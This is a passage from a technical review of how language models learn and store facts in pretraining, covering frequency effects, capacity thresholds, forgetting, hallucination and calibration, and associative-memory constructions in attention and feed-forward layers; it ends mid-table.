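*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a related result for facts stated in the prompt. After 17 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B named the right one of four stated answers in 24.9% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. The model seems to have learned to identify the available answers before it learned to match each one to its subject. Because it had to find the answer in the prompt, this result is only weak evidence about the order in which facts enter the weights.

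Accuracy alone would have been misleading on the comparison task. The 1B model scored 67% after 5 billion tokens, 44% after 693 billion and 61% at the end. The early score was probably high because larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so choosing the more familiar name works better than choosing by position. Unlike the linear toy model, which always reaches the right answers eventually, the 1B and 7B models still relied on position after about 4 trillion tokens.

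## How do frequency and repetition change when a fact is learned?

The example with 1,000 birthplaces assumed that a fact half as common takes twice as long to learn. This rule doesn't always hold in experiments with uneven data. Frequent subjects can help a model learn about rare ones sooner, and a model may never learn a fact that is too rare, however long it trains.

### A few frequent people shorten the plateau

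Zucchet and colleagues repeated their biography experiments with some people appearing more often than others. In one version, they ranked the people and made the probability of drawing the person at rank $i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. Everyone is equally likely to be drawn when $\alpha = 0$, while $\alpha = 1$ gives Zipf's law, the pattern of frequencies in the birthplace example. The evaluation still counted everyone equally.

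The table shows what the exponent does to a run with 64,000 people and 16,000 steps of 128 biographies.

| Exponent α | Share of biographies about the most frequent 1% of people | Appearances of the median person | Appearances of the rarest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 32 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 20 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 60% | 5.5 | 2.7 |

The plateau was shortest with exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Larger exponents made it longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the few most frequent people.

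This fits the explanation that the plateau lasts until the model has learned to attend to names. The model can learn this from a small group of people who appear often, and the skill carries over to everyone else. After the plateau, uneven data becomes a drawback because the average loss then depends mostly on the rarest people, whom the model learns last. With an exponent of 0.8, the rarest person appears 7 times instead of 32.

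The best exponent for a whole run therefore depends on how much of the run the plateau takes up. The data distribution that gave the lowest final loss was more uneven when the population was larger or the training shorter.

In another version, a fixed group of "celebrities" was several times as likely to appear as everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues found benefits similar to those of the power law. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that including celebrities in the training data helped. Zucchet and colleagues suspect the effect was stronger in that earlier study because non-celebrities had only one biography each.

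One of their runs had 128,000 people, including 8,000 celebrities who were each eight times as likely to appear as anyone else. After 16,000 steps, each celebrity had appeared about 89 times and each of the other people about 11 times. The model was confident and correct about the celebrities, but its accuracy for the other people was about 50%.

### Starting with a subset

If uneven data helps only until the plateau ends, it makes sense to change the data at that point. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with a warm-up, in which the model trains on a subset of the people for a fixed number of steps and then on the whole population, with everyone included in a phase equally likely to appear. With 128,000 people, the model reached an accuracy of 94.92%.

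Another model was trained on only 83,000 people, without a warm-up, to test whether ignoring the rest would work just as well. It reached 97.72% on those people, which corresponds to 63.26% of the full population. The model with the warm-up learned about 50% more.

A warm-up reduces how many times people outside the subset appear. In the longest warm-up tested with this population, the model spent 8,000 of its 16,000 steps on the subset, so it saw about 8 biographies of each person outside it, compared with 16 under uniform training. Since warm-ups still improved the final result, the model must learn more from a biography after the plateau than during it. The results for 128,000 people suggested that an even longer warm-up with a larger subset might work better.

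### How repetition helps with other facts

The one-head toy model does not predict this benefit. Each subject has its own attention weight, so training on France does not increase attention to Japan. The model would leave the plateau early for celebrities, but this would not help it learn about people who rarely appear in the training data.

*The emergence of sparse attention* analyses a model whose examples do share their attention. As described earlier, this model has to find the one relevant token among T tokens, each a vector of d numbers. Suppose that the relevant token is the same special vector in a fraction p of the examples and random in the rest. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

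$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}} .$$

For d = 64, the plateau is 17% shorter when the repeated vector appears in 10% of examples, and 60% shorter when it appears in 30%. The model quickly learns the right output for the repeated vector. Attending to the relevant position then starts to reduce the loss, so attention to that position grows, which speeds up learning for every other vector that appears there. The loss also falls earlier on test examples without the repeated vector.

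The advantage is temporary, because the model later learns the remaining directions more slowly than it would without repetition. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, repetition also shortened the plateau, but the formula no longer fitted well.

### The same fact in different contexts

Two facts can appear equally often but in different numbers of contexts. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) separated frequency from the number of contexts using small transformers and 100 artificial facts. In each fact, a source token predicts a target token later in a 50-token sequence. One of ten templates supplies the filler tokens around them. Templates can differ in which filler token tends to follow which, in where the source and target tokens appear, or in both.

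The researchers varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine, while training the model on each fact about the same number of times. In familiar templates, every model eventually recalled all the facts, but this took longer when each fact appeared in more templates. Results in templates where a fact had never appeared depended on how the templates differed.

| What differs between templates | Each fact in one or two templates | Each fact in nine templates |
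|---|---|---|
| Filler patterns | Recall slightly delayed, filler predictions deteriorate | Both succeed, recall is slower |
| Positions of the fact | Recall fails, filler predictions are fine | Both succeed, recall is slightly slower |
| Both | Recall and filler predictions fail | Both succeed, recall is slower |

As with the celebrities, repetition helped early in training, while variety helped later. After 3,000 steps, facts with a moderate number of contexts had the highest recall in new templates. By 16,000 steps, models trained with the most variety had caught up. Models trained with very little variety still failed, except when the fact always appeared in the same positions.

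Behnia and colleagues replaced parts of a model with the corresponding parts of one that had already trained on varied data. When they replaced the output vectors, high variety no longer slowed recall. These vectors are the values in associative memory terms, so the delay came partly from learning the values and not only from attention. To repair recall after training with little variety, they had to replace the output vectors together with either the embeddings or the attention patterns.

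More complicated filler also delayed the learning of facts, and adding more facts delayed the learning of filler patterns, but by less.

### Small gains that fade

In real pretraining, two mentions of a rare fact can be thousands of steps apart, with unrelated text in between. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues measured what happens between mentions by resuming the pretraining of OLMo checkpoints on the original data and inserting passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, 100 steps apart, while others appeared ten times in different words or only once.

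The probability of the right phrase rose soon after the model saw each passage, then declined as it trained on other text. What remained of each gain added up over repeated exposures. The share of the gain that survived fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences, but these gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were about level. This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that paraphrasing raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, as reported in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026). Training length may explain part of the difference. In Behnia and colleagues' experiments, variety hurt at first and helped later, so ten exposures may be too few for the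 benefit to appear.

A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than a 1-billion-parameter model did. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion, perhaps because the circuit for recalling facts had already formed by the earlier checkpoint.

Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold". If the gain from one mention disappears before the next one, the model starts from scratch each time and never learns the fact. They estimated how long the gain takes to disappear by extending the fitted lines to zero, not by training a model with such long gaps between mentions. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the estimated interval dozens of times shorter, measured in tokens. Large batches should therefore help a model keep rarer facts.

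More training does not always improve recall, even for frequent subjects. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports experiments that continued pretraining existing models on new documents, training only small matrices added to each model. Recall improved and then worsened for frequent subjects, and it barely improved for rare ones. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, recall peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting their text.

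### Counting facts in natural text

When researchers invent the facts a model is trained on, they can count exactly how often each one appears. Counting is harder in natural text, where a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by labelling the people, places and other entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the labelled text. Every 20,000 steps, they tested which facts the largest model had learned or forgotten and counted how often each fact had appeared since the previous test.

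The model both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared one to ten times, so frequency did not fully determine what it learned. But some of these changes may not reflect stored knowledge. A model can guess a person's religion or country without knowing anything about the person, and a small shift between two likely answers can look like learning or forgetting.

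Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. Among the most frequent facts, those the model answered correctly were more likely to have appeared with both names written out. We would expect this if the name is the key, because a passage that says only "he" or "the team" does not present the key directly. However, Gottesman and colleagues did not change the wording to test whether it caused the difference.

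*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through OLMo-7B's training. It measured a fact's frequency as the number of documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of correct recall was weak at step 10,000, but it reached 0.95 by step 30,000 and was 0.93 at step 400,000.

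Frequency is a much weaker predictor of whether the model recalls an individual fact. The researchers looked for the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. In English, the best threshold was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been almost as accurate. In Arabic, the best threshold classified 83% of the facts correctly, and nearly all the errors were facts the model recalled even though they were rare in Arabic text.

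The study attributes such surprises mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are more common. The model's internal vectors for these prompts were closer to those for their English versions than was the case for rare facts it got wrong. If the two versions have overlapping keys, training on the English fact also strengthens the Arabic one, so interference can help when both keys lead to the same answer. However, many of the surprises were about continents and religions, which a model can often guess correctly.

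### Facts that a model never learns

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. They found that a small change in the share of biographies could determine whether a model had learned almost none of them or most of them after 32 billion tokens.

| Model | Biographies | Share of training text | Accuracy on biographies |
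|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | Near zero |
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | Above 30% | Rises steadily with the share |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | Near zero |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | 40% | 80% |

Longer training did not solve the problem. With a 20% share of biographies, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens of training, in which it saw each biography about 3,000 times. By contrast, the model that Zucchet and colleagues trained with a warm-up had only 44 million non-embedding parameters and saw each person about 16 times on average, but it had no web text to learn.

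When the share of biographies was above 40%, halving it roughly doubled the training time needed, as in the toy model. With smaller shares, the time grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, training took more than twice as long as an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares predicted.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a knapsack problem. A model has limited capacity, so it does best by storing whatever reduces its loss most per bit. Storing one bit about a fact reduces loss in proportion to how often that fact appears. For web text, each added bit reduces loss by less as the model grows, because the first bits capture common words and grammar and later ones capture rarer patterns. In a small model, the next pattern in the web text still reduces loss more per bit than any biography would, so the best use of its capacity is to store no biographies. The biographies are all equally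 common, so they become worth storing at the same point, which makes the change sudden.

The 70-million-parameter model could learn most of the same biographies when they made up more of the text, so limited capacity alone would not cause this effect. Nichani and colleagues found that when models train only on facts, the number they can store grows smoothly in proportion to the number of weights.

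The theory also predicts how rare a fact can be before a model skips it. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as $M^{-\alpha}$, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}} .$$

Here α is the exponent for model size, not the one for how often people appear. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283 on web text, so the threshold should fall with an exponent of 1.283. With biographies of varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts roughly 14 times as rare.

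A similar trend appears in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, with Wikipedia page views as the estimate of how common each fact was. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) builds a frequency threshold into a formula for the share of facts that a model recalls. The formula fits well within model families, but the data cannot separately confirm its assumptions about how frequency and model size affect storage.

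If the threshold is real, leaving out some of the facts should help a model learn more of them, because those that remain appear more often. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when it trained on all 1.28 million biographies, with accuracy near zero. Its accuracy rose to 23.53% when it trained on a quarter of them and to 39.81% with 56.25% of them, but fell back to near zero with 62.5%. Leaving people out was a poor strategy in the experiment with 83,000 people, because there the model could learn nearly everyone with a warm-up.

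Adding short summaries also raises the frequency of each fact without using much more text. With Wikipedia biographies, this increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

### From fading gains to limited capacity

The knapsack theory describes an ideal learner, so it does not explain how gradient descent comes to leave out rare facts. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) suggest a mechanism in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained linear networks on a mixture of regression tasks, each made up of many features. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of that task the feature explains.

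For example, suppose that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. A network with room for five would also learn the rare task's first feature, because the common task's fifth feature has a utility of only 0.04.

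To see how this happens during training, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then inserted a batch of it. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next one, while wide networks kept more of it and added to it each time. A wide network has enough room to learn the common tasks almost completely, so the gradients from those tasks become small and stop overwriting the rare task. In OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned new tasks that were both rare and complex. Gradients for different tasks also interfered less in the larger models.

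These were tasks, not individual facts, but the mechanism could connect the fading gains in OLMo with the sudden jumps in the biography mixtures. The model would keep relearning and forgetting a fact below the threshold. The capacity theory is still incomplete because it does not account for batch size, which strongly affected how long gains lasted in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

### Where the associative memory model fits

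An associative memory with overlapping keys can account for part of this. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) uses a memory matrix to store facts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Each fact's outer product is weighted according to the training data and method, and the embedding dimension d sets the capacity. If the weight grows with frequency, interference from common facts can exceed the signal from a rare one, just as Tokyo, stored at double strength, outscored Paris in the three-capital example. A larger d reduces the overlap between random keys, so rarer facts can still be recalled.

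The equations for learning times leave this out because their keys are orthogonal. Under these equations, the model takes longer to learn a rare subject but always learns it eventually. The equations also use averaged gradients, so there are no gaps between exposures in which the model could lose some of what it learned.

Overlapping keys and random batches could make a fact fade, since each step on another fact can disturb the memory. But in a memory that stores only facts, only other facts can cause this disturbance. In OLMo, most of the training between two mentions of a fact is on grammar, style, code and other subjects, which all use the same weights. None of the toy models discussed so far predicts how fast a fact should fade under such training, or explains why the loss should follow the logarithm of the number of steps.

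## Does a model hallucinate before it has stored any facts?

Two research groups seem to disagree about when hallucination begins. Nichani and colleagues call it hallucination when, during the plateau, the model names a random capital because it has learned nothing about France yet. Zucchet and colleagues found that hallucinations start after the plateau, just as the model starts learning about individual people.

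They are describing different errors. On the plateau, the model makes a population guess, which is a plausible answer drawn from the relation-only prediction. Zucchet and colleagues mean an overconfident answer, where the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer about someone it has never seen. (Fine-tuning can cause a third kind of error, in which the model gets a question wrong that it used to get right.)

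### Eight possible capitals

Suppose each country's capital is picked at random from eight cities, and several countries may share one. On the plateau, the model gives each city a probability of 1/8, whatever the country. Its loss is log 8, or 2.08 nats, which is the no-knowledge baseline.

After the plateau, the model has learned the capitals of the countries in its training data. Suppose someone asks about a country that was not in the data, and the model gives one city a probability of 0.7 and the other seven about 0.043 each. Since the model has no information about this country, the favoured city is right one time in eight. The loss is 0.36 nats when that city is right and 3.15 when it is wrong, so the average is 2.80.

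| | Any country, on the plateau | Unseen country, after the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 12.5% | 70% |
| How often that answer is right | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| How often a sampled answer is wrong | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average loss (baseline 2.08) | 2.08 | 2.80 |

The population guess and the overconfident answer are wrong equally often and differ only in confidence. Of the two, just the population guess is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain.

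The loss is therefore a useful test. When the model knows nothing about a subject, any departure from the true frequencies raises the average loss above the baseline, so a higher loss reveals unfounded confidence that accuracy would miss. A user sees neither number, only the name of a city, so both errors look like the same fluent but false answer.

### A test with unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 invented people left out of the training data. These people's attributes came from the same lists as everyone else's, so the baseline was still 6.78 nats. Soon after the plateau, the loss on the unseen people rose above this baseline. The model began giving overconfident answers just as it began to learn about the people in its training data.

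The model was still less confident about unseen people than about known ones. Its most likely token had a lower probability on average, and its predictions were more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations can be detected to some extent. But these averages over thousands of people do not show how well anyone could judge a single answer, because the model may be as confident in some answers about unseen people as it is in answers about known ones.

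The overconfidence may arise because the model rarely sees new names during training. With 64,000 people and 128 biographies per step, more than 98% of the people have appeared at least once after 2,000 steps. From then on, almost every name is a repeat, so little in training discourages confident answers about unfamiliar names. However, Zucchet and colleagues saw much the same results when they gradually added people during training. This counts against the explanation, unless the added people made up too small a share of the biographies to matter.

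### How overlapping keys could cause false confidence

An associative memory returns something for any key, including one it has never stored. In the three-capital example, the keys for France, Japan and Egypt are orthogonal. If an unseen country has the key (0.8, 0.6, 0), it overlaps with France's key by 0.8 and with Japan's by 0.6, so the memory returns 0.8 times Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo.

The model's confidence in the resulting answer depends on how strongly the memory stores its facts. Training strengthens them until the known answers have probabilities near 1. The next table shows the effect of multiplying the whole matrix by a strength factor, assuming that the unseen country's capital is equally likely to be any of the three cities.

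| Strength of the stored facts | Probability of Paris for France | Probability of the top answer for the unseen country | Average loss for the unseen country (baseline 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 34% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 58% | 44% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 99% | 72% | 1.99 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 3.46 |

The pattern is the same as in the test with unseen people. When the memory has stored almost nothing, the model spreads probability evenly over the possible answers, and its loss is at the baseline. As the model learns the known facts, its loss on the unseen country rises above the baseline, but it remains less confident about that country than about France.

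In the biography data, an unseen person shares a first, middle or last name with about 200 of the 64,000 known people. About one in five unseen people share two of their three names with somebody in the training data. If similar names have similar keys, the model might give an unseen person called James Frida Young some of James Frida Zhu's attributes.

This is still a hypothesis. Zucchet and colleagues suggest a version of it for future work, in which adding people to a linear memory of fixed size brings the keys closer together, which should make unseen names harder to distinguish and increase hallucinations. They did not test this or establish which known people influence the answers about strangers. One could check whether the wrong answers tend to be the attributes of people with similar names.

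The one-head toy model cannot produce overconfident answers of this kind, because its keys are orthogonal. An unseen subject's weights stay at their tiny starting values, so the model would make population guesses about that subject forever.

### Why facts seen only once lead to errors

Kalai and Vempala argue that even with perfect training data and an ideal learning method, a model would still make some errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Their argument is statistical and does not depend on how a model stores facts.

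Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% of its probability to statements about such people's birthdays. Nothing in the data distinguishes each person's right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

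Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They proved that with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If sr is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. They also proved that some calibrated method has an error rate barely above sr, so the bound cannot be much higher.

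The training loss gives a reason to assume calibration. To measure δ, one selects all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability and compares how often they occur in the training data with how often the model produces them. If the two frequencies differ, multiplying the probabilities of all those responses by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss. A model trained to a minimum of this loss should therefore have a δ near zero, if it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

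A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text badly. Developers give up some calibration in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so afterwards.

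The bound explains neither of the two errors in the biography and toy experiments. In Nichani and colleagues' theory, the model trains on the average over all possible sequences, so no fact counts as seen only once and the bound is zero. Yet with eight capitals, a model on the plateau is calibrated but wrong seven times out of eight, because it has not learned facts that are in its data. The statistical argument is about what an ideal learner could learn from the data, while the associative memory models describe what gradient descent has stored so far.

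The unseen people in Zucchet and colleagues' test fall outside the bound for another reason. Each person in the training data appears about 32 times, so almost nobody appears just once. A low training loss requires the model to be calibrated only on questions like those in training, and the training data has no questions about the unseen people. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of shift between training and test questions as a separate cause of error.

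Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent titles of books and articles, since most real titles appear many times in the training data. They suggest the model's limited capacity as one possible cause, which would fit Gu and colleagues' finding that a small model can fail to store facts it has seen thousands of times.

### How a model comes to represent truth

A model would make fewer false statements if it could detect them. Earlier studies found that in many language models, a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer associative memory model to show how this separation could arise.

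Each training sequence contains two facts, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In most sequences both answers are right, and in the rest both are random. Checking the first answer helps to predict the second. If the first is wrong, the model should spread its probability over many answers instead of concentrating it on Tokyo. With many possible answers, this check lowers the loss by at most 0.69 nats per sequence, when half of the sequences are true, and by only 0.056 nats when 99% are true, as in the main experiment.

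In a simplified version with orthogonal embeddings, the memory compares the answer it has stored with the one in the text. At "France", the attention head adds the value for Paris and subtracts France's key. At "Paris", it adds France's key and subtracts the value for Paris. If all these terms have strength 1, they cancel exactly. After "France, Tokyo", four terms remain, and their sum has squared length 4.

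A normalisation layer then divides everything at that position by the vector's length. The vector is shorter after a true statement than after a false one, so the division leaves the next answer with a higher score and the model is more confident. Because of this difference in length, a linear classifier can distinguish true statements from false ones after normalisation but not before.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with learned embeddings on 512 subjects, and it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. For a long time after that, it gave the memorised answer a probability near 1 even when the first statement was false. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model began to lower its confidence after false statements at about the same time. The signal took longer to appear when fewer sequences were false, and it never appeared when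 all were true.

A similar order appeared more gradually in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Ravfogel and colleagues gave its checkpoints a series of statements that were all true or all false, followed by a fact to complete. In the table, a classifier score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

| Training step | Facts recalled | Score of the truth classifier |
|---|---|---|
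| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 (end) | 88% | 0.83 |

Recall and the truth signal overlap in time in this model, perhaps because it keeps receiving new facts. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal here, so large models may not use the toy model's mechanism.

The reason for learning the signal is better supported. When two false sentences preceded a fact, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave the right answer a probability about 4.6 times lower than when two true sentences did. Shifting the model's internal vectors in the "true" direction tended to raise that probability. It is less certain that false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false occurred together in news articles twice as often as chance would predict. But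 that label marks events described in the article as not having happened, and such descriptions can be true.

In the toy mechanism, a truth signal depends on comparison with a stored fact, so it would do little to catch overconfident answers. Ravfogel and colleagues did not study unseen subjects, but the same arithmetic applies to the unseen country whose key overlaps with those of France and Japan. If the model answers "Paris" and then checks that answer, most of the terms cancel because the memory also returned Paris. The squared length of the remainder is 0.8, much closer to the 0 of a true statement than to the 4 of a false one, so the wrong answer would register as close to true.

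### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

The toy task has no "I don't know" answer. The probabilities of the possible answers must add up to 1, so a model's lack of knowledge can show up only as an even spread across them. A single sampled answer doesn't show that spread. Adding "I don't know" to the list would change nothing by itself, because it never occurs in the data and training would soon reduce its probability to almost zero. The invented biographies have the same limitation, since every sentence states an attribute.

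Commercial chatbots can decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

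They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 50% sure.

| Response | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Population guess | 0.125 | −0.75 |
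| Overconfident answer, going by the model's 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident answer, in reality | 0.125 | −0.75 |

The penalty discourages a model from making population guesses. An overconfident model would still answer, because its own probabilities imply an expected gain. Training with penalties could correct this, but probably only if the training included questions about unfamiliar subjects.

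*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores answers to factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers and none for declining. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know. The table adds results from two of the firm's posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

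| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, the one with a hallucination rate of 4% answers 1.6% of all questions wrongly, and the one with a rate of 59% answers almost 24% wrongly. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

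These rates depend on more than how many facts a model has stored. LFM3-1.7B is small but rarely guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often at high effort than at medium effort, although the setting does not change its weights. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it does not get right.

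The toy models don't explain this choice between answering and declining, because they can only answer. The benchmark records only the final answer, so it counts a population guess and an overconfident answer as the same mistake. To tell them apart, a tester would also need the probability the model assigned to each wrong answer.

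## Can attention store facts as well as feed-forward layers in a toy transformer?

A transformer could store facts in the output-value matrices of its attention heads or in its feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues wanted to find out how large each would have to be. They first calculated how much a single associative memory with fixed random embeddings can store, then built one-layer transformers from such memories.

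### How many facts fit into one memory

Suppose a matrix stores N associations, each with its own answer, and the keys and values are random d-dimensional unit vectors. By Theorem 1, the plain sum of outer products very probably recalls every association if d² is at least N times some power of log N. Since the matrix has d² weights, the number of facts it can store grows in proportion to the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors.

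The proof follows the right answer's lead over a single wrong answer. The lead is 1 on average, and interference gives it a variance of about

$$\frac{2}{d} + \frac{2N}{d^2} .$$

If the interference roughly follows a bell curve, a matrix with 512 dimensions should recall 3,000 facts without a mistake. With 10,000 facts, an average of about two wrong answers would score higher than each right one. Doubling the dimension to 1,024 lets the matrix store almost four times as many facts.

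Orthogonal embeddings avoid interference but leave most of the matrix unused. With one-hot keys and values, each fact occupies a single entry, so a 512-dimensional memory is full after 512 facts, with the rest of its 262,144 entries still zero. Random embeddings spread every fact over the whole matrix, so the facts share weights. Retrieval still works because the right answer only has to score higher than the others. Nichani and colleagues contrast this with Hopfield networks, an older kind of associative memory that has to reproduce the stored pattern and can hold only about as many patterns as it has dimensions.

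Facts that share an answer are harder to store in a d-dimensional linear memory. Each of them adds about 1/d to the variance of that answer's score, compared with 2/d² for an unrelated fact. If 1,000 people in a 512-dimensional memory speak French, the variance of the score for "French" is nearly 2, which is enough to wipe out the correct answer's lead of 1 for many people who speak another language. The capacity can then fall to about d facts.

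Theorem 2 shows that a feed-forward layer with m neurons, and therefore 2md weights, can store about md associations, again up to logarithmic factors. In the construction, the first matrix is random, the second contains the stored values, and the nonlinear function between them in effect raises the overlap between two keys to a power. In the three-capital example, France's and Japan's keys overlapped by 0.6. Cubing that overlap gives 0.216, so even if Tokyo were stored at double strength, it would score only 0.43 on France's key, below Paris's score of 1.

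Nichani and colleagues also trained both kinds of memory and searched for the largest number of associations, N, that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The number of weights needed grew as N log N, except in a feed-forward memory with only 32 possible answers, where it grew in proportion to N.

The logarithmic factors in the theorems can be enormous. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a feed-forward layer that needs only about F log F weights to store F facts, improving the earlier guarantee by a factor of (log F)¹¹. For a million facts, that factor is in the trillions, so the earlier guarantee is no use for estimating the size of an actual layer. The measured gap was much smaller, with the older construction needing 10 to 104 times as many weights as their best one for the same number of facts.

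### Storing facts in attention

Suppose a model has to store four facts: the capital of France is Paris, its currency is the euro, the capital of Japan is Tokyo, and its currency is the yen. One attention head attends to the country and another to the relation, and each adds to the score of every answer that goes with its token. The question about France's capital produces these scores.

| Token | Paris | Euro | Tokyo | Yen |
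|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only Paris gets support from both tokens. With random embeddings, the scores are approximate, but the proof of Theorem 3 bounds each head's contribution to within 0.2 of its target, so the right answer scores at least 1.6 and every other answer at most 1.4. In a larger task, the subjects and relations are split across many heads. If the sequence contains none of a head's tokens, that head attends to the end-of-sequence token and adds nothing.

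This construction depends on each relation having its own set of answers. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) gives an example where two relations, birthplace and home, share the same set. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia. Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. If every token supported all its answers equally, Astrid's two countries would always tie, so Wong's solution uses unequal strengths.

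| Token | Support for Singapore | Support for Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| "Astrid" | 0 | 0 |
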